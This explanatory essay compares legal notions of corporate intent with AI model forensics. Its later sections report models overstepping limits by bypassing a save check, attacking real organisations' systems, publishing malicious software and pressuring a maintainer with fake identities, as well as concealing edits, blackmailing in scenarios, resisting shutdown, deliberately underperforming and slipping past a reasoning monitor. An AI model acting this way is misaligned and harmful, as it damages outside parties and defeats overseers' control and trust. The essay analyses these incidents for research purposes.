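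Adding up what different people in a company know is most reasonable where the company has a duty to bring the facts together, as a bank does with large cash withdrawals, but it is a poor way to show intent. To choose the refusals for the sake of the savings, someone at the insurer would first have had to connect the model to the refusals. If all three reports had reached one meeting and the people there had left the model running, an investigator would have a decision to examine.

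### Arranging not to know

Some people deliberately avoid learning about a harm. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the U.S. Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent.

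A manager at the insurer who suspects the labels are bad and cancels the audit would probably meet both conditions, but one who inherited a system with no audits and has never wondered about the labels would not. The patients fare just as badly in both cases, so the rule doesn't cover many harmful arrangements.

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, calls some of these arrangements *accountability sinks*. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he describes systems in which a rule or procedure replaces a decision, so the people affected can't find anyone who is responsible for it or able to change it. In one of his examples, employees of the airline KLM put 440 live squirrels through a shredder at Amsterdam's airport in 1999, because the squirrels had arrived without the right papers and a government department had ordered their destruction. The staff had no authority to change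 the rule, which was made by officials who didn't have to see the squirrels.

A patient refused by the insurer calls a clerk, who can't override the model. The vendor explains that its clients choose the threshold. The manager who chose it sees only monthly totals, and nobody passes on what the patient said. No one has to lie or hide anything, and each person may be telling the truth when they say they didn't know.

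Although Davies admires Stafford Beer, who judged systems by what they do, the existence of an accountability sink doesn't show that somebody built it to avoid blame. It may have grown out of ordinary attempts to save time and treat everyone alike. To find out, an investigator could propose an easy fix, such as sending the manager 20 refused claims to read each month. If the manager welcomes the idea, the gap was probably an oversight, but a manager who asks the lawyers whether reading the claims would create liability already suspects what is in them.

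### Is legal intent a fact or a tool?

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report on what was in somebody's mind. In one well-known case, a man who claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm still had to sell it, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds.

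They apply this to AI agents, which may do harmful things that no person at the company specifically chose. In their view, a court should ask whether treating the conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the law in question, and hold the people and companies behind the agent responsible. It needn't decide whether the agent "really" had an intention.

Gervais and Nay also tested whether AI agents show the persistence that courts treat as a sign of purpose in people. They had an agent set up a web server while they introduced problems such as missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They had given it that goal, though, so we can learn little from the experiment about harm that an agent causes while pursuing a goal.

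Their account fits contracts and companies well but criminal law less well. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), about a scrap dealer who took old bomb casings from an Air Force range, to show that courts infer intent from circumstances. But the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he honestly thought the casings were abandoned. The jury would have had to infer that belief from the evidence, but it would have been inferring what he actually believed, not a legal invention.

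If Gervais and Nay are right, investigators should be careful about using verdicts as evidence of a plan. A court may call a harm intentional because doing so places the cost on the company best able to prevent it. This can be a good reason to make the company pay, but a regulator would still have to find out what its managers wanted before deciding whether to replace them or change their bonuses.

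### What internal documents can prove

Internal documents are usually the best evidence of what managers wanted, but the public sees only a selection. Suppose employees of a careful company write ten million messages a year, and one in a million sounds callous about children. After ten years the company has 100 such messages, while a reckless company might have 1,000. A lawyer who needs ten for a trial can find them at either company, so the ten messages alone don't show which kind of company it is. A random sample of messages about the same product would be more informative, as would the number of documents the lawyers searched.

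Meta's lawyers also choose which documents to show the jury, which partly corrects for the other side's selection. If Meta had a record of dropping a profitable feature because it hurt teenagers, its lawyers had good reason to present it, since it would be strong evidence that the company took the danger seriously. If they looked for such a record and found none, that would count against the company, though less than an explicit decision to accept the harm.

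A document may also express only one employee's view. The line about "tweens" could come from a strategy that executives adopted or from a presentation that everyone forgot. An investigator should find out who received it, whether anyone objected, and whether budgets or targets changed afterwards. Readers can misunderstand the wording too, as Vaughan found when she compared the Challenger commission's reading of NASA's memos with the way engineers used the same terms.

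Testimony doesn't always supply the missing evidence. According to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, the Los Angeles jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, and K.G.M.'s lawyer credited this to catching a well-prepared witness off guard. An honest executive might also look evasive when a skilled lawyer asks about an old memo.

A stronger record would document one warning from the discovery of the harm to the decision about it. Suppose a social media company switches off autoplay for a random half of its teenage users. Those teenagers sleep better and report less distress, but they watch 3% fewer videos. Researchers send the results to the executive in charge and recommend switching autoplay off for all teenagers. The executive replies that the company can't accept a 3% drop in viewing.

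This exchange would show that someone with authority knew about the harm, had a way to reduce it, and rejected that option to keep viewing time up. That is conscious disregard, and most juries would quickly find it so. The distress would still be a side effect, because the executive would gladly have kept the extra viewing time without it.

If courts punished companies only for what they knew, executives would have a reason to cancel this kind of research, because a company that never ran the experiment would have much less incriminating evidence in its files. The negligence question in Los Angeles removes some of that advantage, because a company that should have known about a danger can be liable even if it never looked for it. But punitive damages in California still depend largely on what a company's leaders knew, so a company that studies the harm it causes and then does nothing takes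 a greater legal risk than one that never studies it.

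## Whether a misbehaving AI model meant what it did

AI models leave a fuller record of their decisions than companies do, because most recent language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before and between their actions. Researchers can also return a model to the moment before its decision, change one fact and let it decide again, which no court can do with an executive.

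Many researchers who study these records are looking for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. Sceptics think the search has gone badly so far, and some doubt that a language model's threats and lies reveal any intention.

### Lessons from the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Stories like this convinced many people that apes could talk. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in no real order. The simpler explanation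 was that Nim kept signing until somebody gave him the orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model reportedly pretended to be blind to get a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

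They also complain that experiments lack comparisons. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish its maths problems no matter what, and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on working. The model could be protecting itself, or it could be coping badly with contradictory instructions. Nobody can tell which without also testing a contradiction that has nothing to do with shutdown, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. The model might waver in the same way there.

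Their last comparison is with an actor, who can play a convincing gangster without being inclined to hurt anyone off stage. This is a good reason to distrust experiments in which researchers write a sinister story and the model plays its part. The comparison is less comforting once a model has access to real systems, because if the model deletes a company's files, the company has lost them whatever role the model was playing.

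Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI models scheme. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. A year later, the institute had to explain a case of its own.

### Blackmail as something learned from people

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that models can threaten and deceive without malice. Language models learn from records of how people deal with one another, which are full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. The paper treats blackmail as an extreme version of ordinary bargaining that combines the coercion of a superior with the price of a market deal. On this view, a model that blackmails someone is repeating what people often do when they hold a secret and have few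 other options. Training a model to be helpful and polite makes such behaviour rarer but doesn't remove what the model has learned.

This explains where a model got the idea of blackmail, but not whether it made a particular threat in order to achieve something. Human blackmailers also learned the idea from other people, and we still say they meant what they did.

Sornette and colleagues expect coercive behaviour to appear mainly when the stakes are high and the model has few ways out. Researchers can test this by giving a model an easy way to abandon its task. If the argument is right, the model should do less harm.

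### How model forensics works

*Model forensics* means investigating why a model did something harmful or suspicious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developers use to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

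The post calls a harmful action *misalignment* if the system knowingly went against the user's intentions, and a *mistake* if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. A "motive" here is a simple factor that helps to explain what the model does across many situations. This definition is close to Dennett's intentional stance and lets researchers investigate motives without deciding whether a model has experiences.

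*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to find possible explanations, then change its instructions or surroundings to see which explanation predicts its behaviour. They use the chain of thought only as a source of ideas, because it doesn't always show what caused the behaviour. They can't check their explanation against a known answer, so they look for several independent experiments that agree.

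### Why Kimi skipped the repairs

In one case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its own changes. The check would stop anyone from saving new work while the library contained a certain kind of error. The library was already full of such errors, so the check blocked Kimi too. Kimi could either repair them all or disobey its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its chain of thought included remarks that the repairs "would be a lot of work".

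The remarks suggested laziness, but Kimi might have misunderstood the task, or it might have known that the user would object. The researchers worked out what each explanation predicted:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding effort | It will use the workaround less often as the number of errors falls | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | When asked what someone else should do, it will sometimes say to leave them | It never said this |
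| Kimi knew that the user would disapprove | After cheating, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround | It did not |

The first two results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding work. The third is much weaker evidence that it didn't know it was doing wrong. Kimi may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of reviews. It may also have been willing to skip work but not to hide it, like an employee who skips a tedious job knowing the manager would object, and doesn't bother to cover it up. *Model Incrimination* also reports that such problems limit what the result can show.

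### When confusion looked like scheming

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that was about to shut them down, even though researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The cause was ambiguity about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. The models stopped once the researchers said that shutting down came first.

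In another case, testers planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up different results. It seemed to be deceiving the user, but Anthropic found that it had interpreted the planted text as an attempt to manipulate it, and it was trained to ignore such attempts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would prevent its release, but it often interpreted this warning as an instruction to do badly.

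The ten cases in the post were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Some of the explanations are also incomplete. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it was instructed to consider what its situation meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the figure to 18%, so the instruction caused most of the blackmail but not all of it.

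An edit that stops bad behaviour also doesn't prove that the model was confused. A clerk who takes office stationery home may stop when the manager puts up a notice, even if he always knew it was wrong. Investigators therefore need edits that clear up a misunderstanding without adding a new prohibition.

The researchers also need to know that their methods can detect deliberate wrongdoing as well as rule it out. They have experimented with two models that both send money to a lookalike email address. The first has instructions to divert the money. The second is trying to pay the right person, but the researchers have edited its records so that the lookalike is the only address it has seen. A good investigation should find that only the first model meant to divert the money.

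### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. They were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products.

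Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September the company revised this view, saying it had made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

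In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that inspect new software for threats. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that attacking the real site would not be okay, and then decided that the site was probably simulated.

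To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that systems were real, Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions and described it as part of the simulation in 72%.

This gap is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The original model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and a reasonable person told the same thing would also interpret ambiguous signs differently. The copies were also answering a direct question that nobody had asked the original.

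### Replaying the decision

*Resampling* provides better evidence. Researchers restart the model many times from one point in the record, with something edited, and count how often it takes the same action. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and made it clearer that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as it had without the edit. If it had been going ahead only because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

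When Anthropic added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model therefore took into account whether its target was real, but it needed near certainty before it would stop.

The model also seemed to carry on partly because it had already started. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it 90% of the time when given just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. Language models work by continuing the text in front of them, so a long record of hacking may make more hacking likely. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same record at the same point, Opus 5 declined to continue every time, whereas Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time.

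Replays of other models gave different results. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, as a careful person would. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one, and always did when they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real.

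Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the two names were nearly identical and it could reach the company's website. Adding a record of the company's history made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded when told it lacked permission, but it considered whether it had permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

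Two of the incidents also fit the prediction that models behave worse when they can't abandon a task. The research model had lost its assigned target when the testing system shut that machine down. When Anthropic replayed that point and offered the model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

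### The British investigation

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident from the same month. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

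Concealment is often strong evidence of a plan, but how strong depends on whom the model believes it is deceiving. Mythos 5 hid its purpose from the maintainer, whom it described as a "persona" in the exercise. If it really believed the maintainer was a fictional character, it was deceiving him as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse. A model working on a long task periodically summarises what it has done and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary on a simulated internet, and separately asked it whether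 the attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (preparing an attack counted as continuing). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, and Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

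Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was engaging in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that its conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

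No clearly invalid arguments were found for the maintainer being real. The errors all supported carrying on, so they look like bias rather than random variation. Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because less capable Claude models made these errors less often.

### How common the behaviour is

To see whether the incident was a freak event, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often each model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped before that stage.

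| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
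| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

These rates depend heavily on the exercise. In Anthropic's own simulated version, where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, although they almost never reached the last stage in AISI's study. In AISI's original exercise, on the real internet, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs. None of these figures applies to ordinary use, where models have more safeguards and users rarely ask them to break into anything.

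### What could mislead the investigators

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no consequences, which would make the tests too pessimistic. They would be too optimistic if a model behaved well because it thought somebody was checking its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. It was right, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suspected in only 2% of runs that researchers were testing its conduct. The newer Claude models suspected this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had improved or had only recognised the test.

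Both investigations also rely on what models write, and on other language models to sort the transcripts. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic also found that one of its automatic monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

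Anthropic tried to look beyond the model's written reasoning with tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up an internal signal that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

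The investigators haven't established where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them complete their tasks, but they had little information about Mythos 5's training. Anthropic, which has that information, found examples of biased reasoning in training records. These did not become more common as training went on, which counts against training having directly rewarded biased reasoning. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, the cause would be an incentive that nobody intended, as in El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches.

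Both organisations have a stake in how the incidents are explained, since Anthropic made the model and AISI gave it internet access. Both have arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information, which could help settle the question about training.

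### Neither a plan nor an innocent mistake

There is little sign that Mythos 5 had a plan of its own. In Anthropic's incidents, the models pursued only their assigned exercises, and they didn't hide their actions from the testers or work with other models. In AISI's incident, one agent did leave public messages offering to collaborate with others, but this was for the same exercise. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 also mostly stopped when it was told unambiguously that the target was real, which a model that wanted to hurt outsiders would have had no reason to do.

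It wasn't an innocent mistake either, because Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its targets were real and could interpret that evidence correctly when asked. More evidence changed its statements much more than its actions.

The definitions used in model forensics cover only models that knew they were defying the user and models that didn't realise they were causing harm, which leaves out the cases in between. Mythos 5 is better described as reckless, in the legal sense. Opus 4.7 was closer to negligent, since it rarely considered whether it had permission.

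Calling a model "reckless" still involves some guesswork, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The best evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk is that it sometimes wrote the risk down. Its answers to later questions are weaker evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one part of its processing driving an action while another represents the action as wrong. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could work out the danger, but not that this knowledge influenced the attack. Courts faced a similar problem with companies whose employees each knew part of the truth.

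The testers' decisions also contributed. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models reached the internet by accident. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider this as models became more capable, which resembles the drift that Vaughan found at NASA. It also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't seemed clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

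Cutting off internet access would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whatever the models' motives, but many useful tasks require it. For those tasks, the replays suggest repeating the limits just before each risky action and giving the model a working way to abandon the task.
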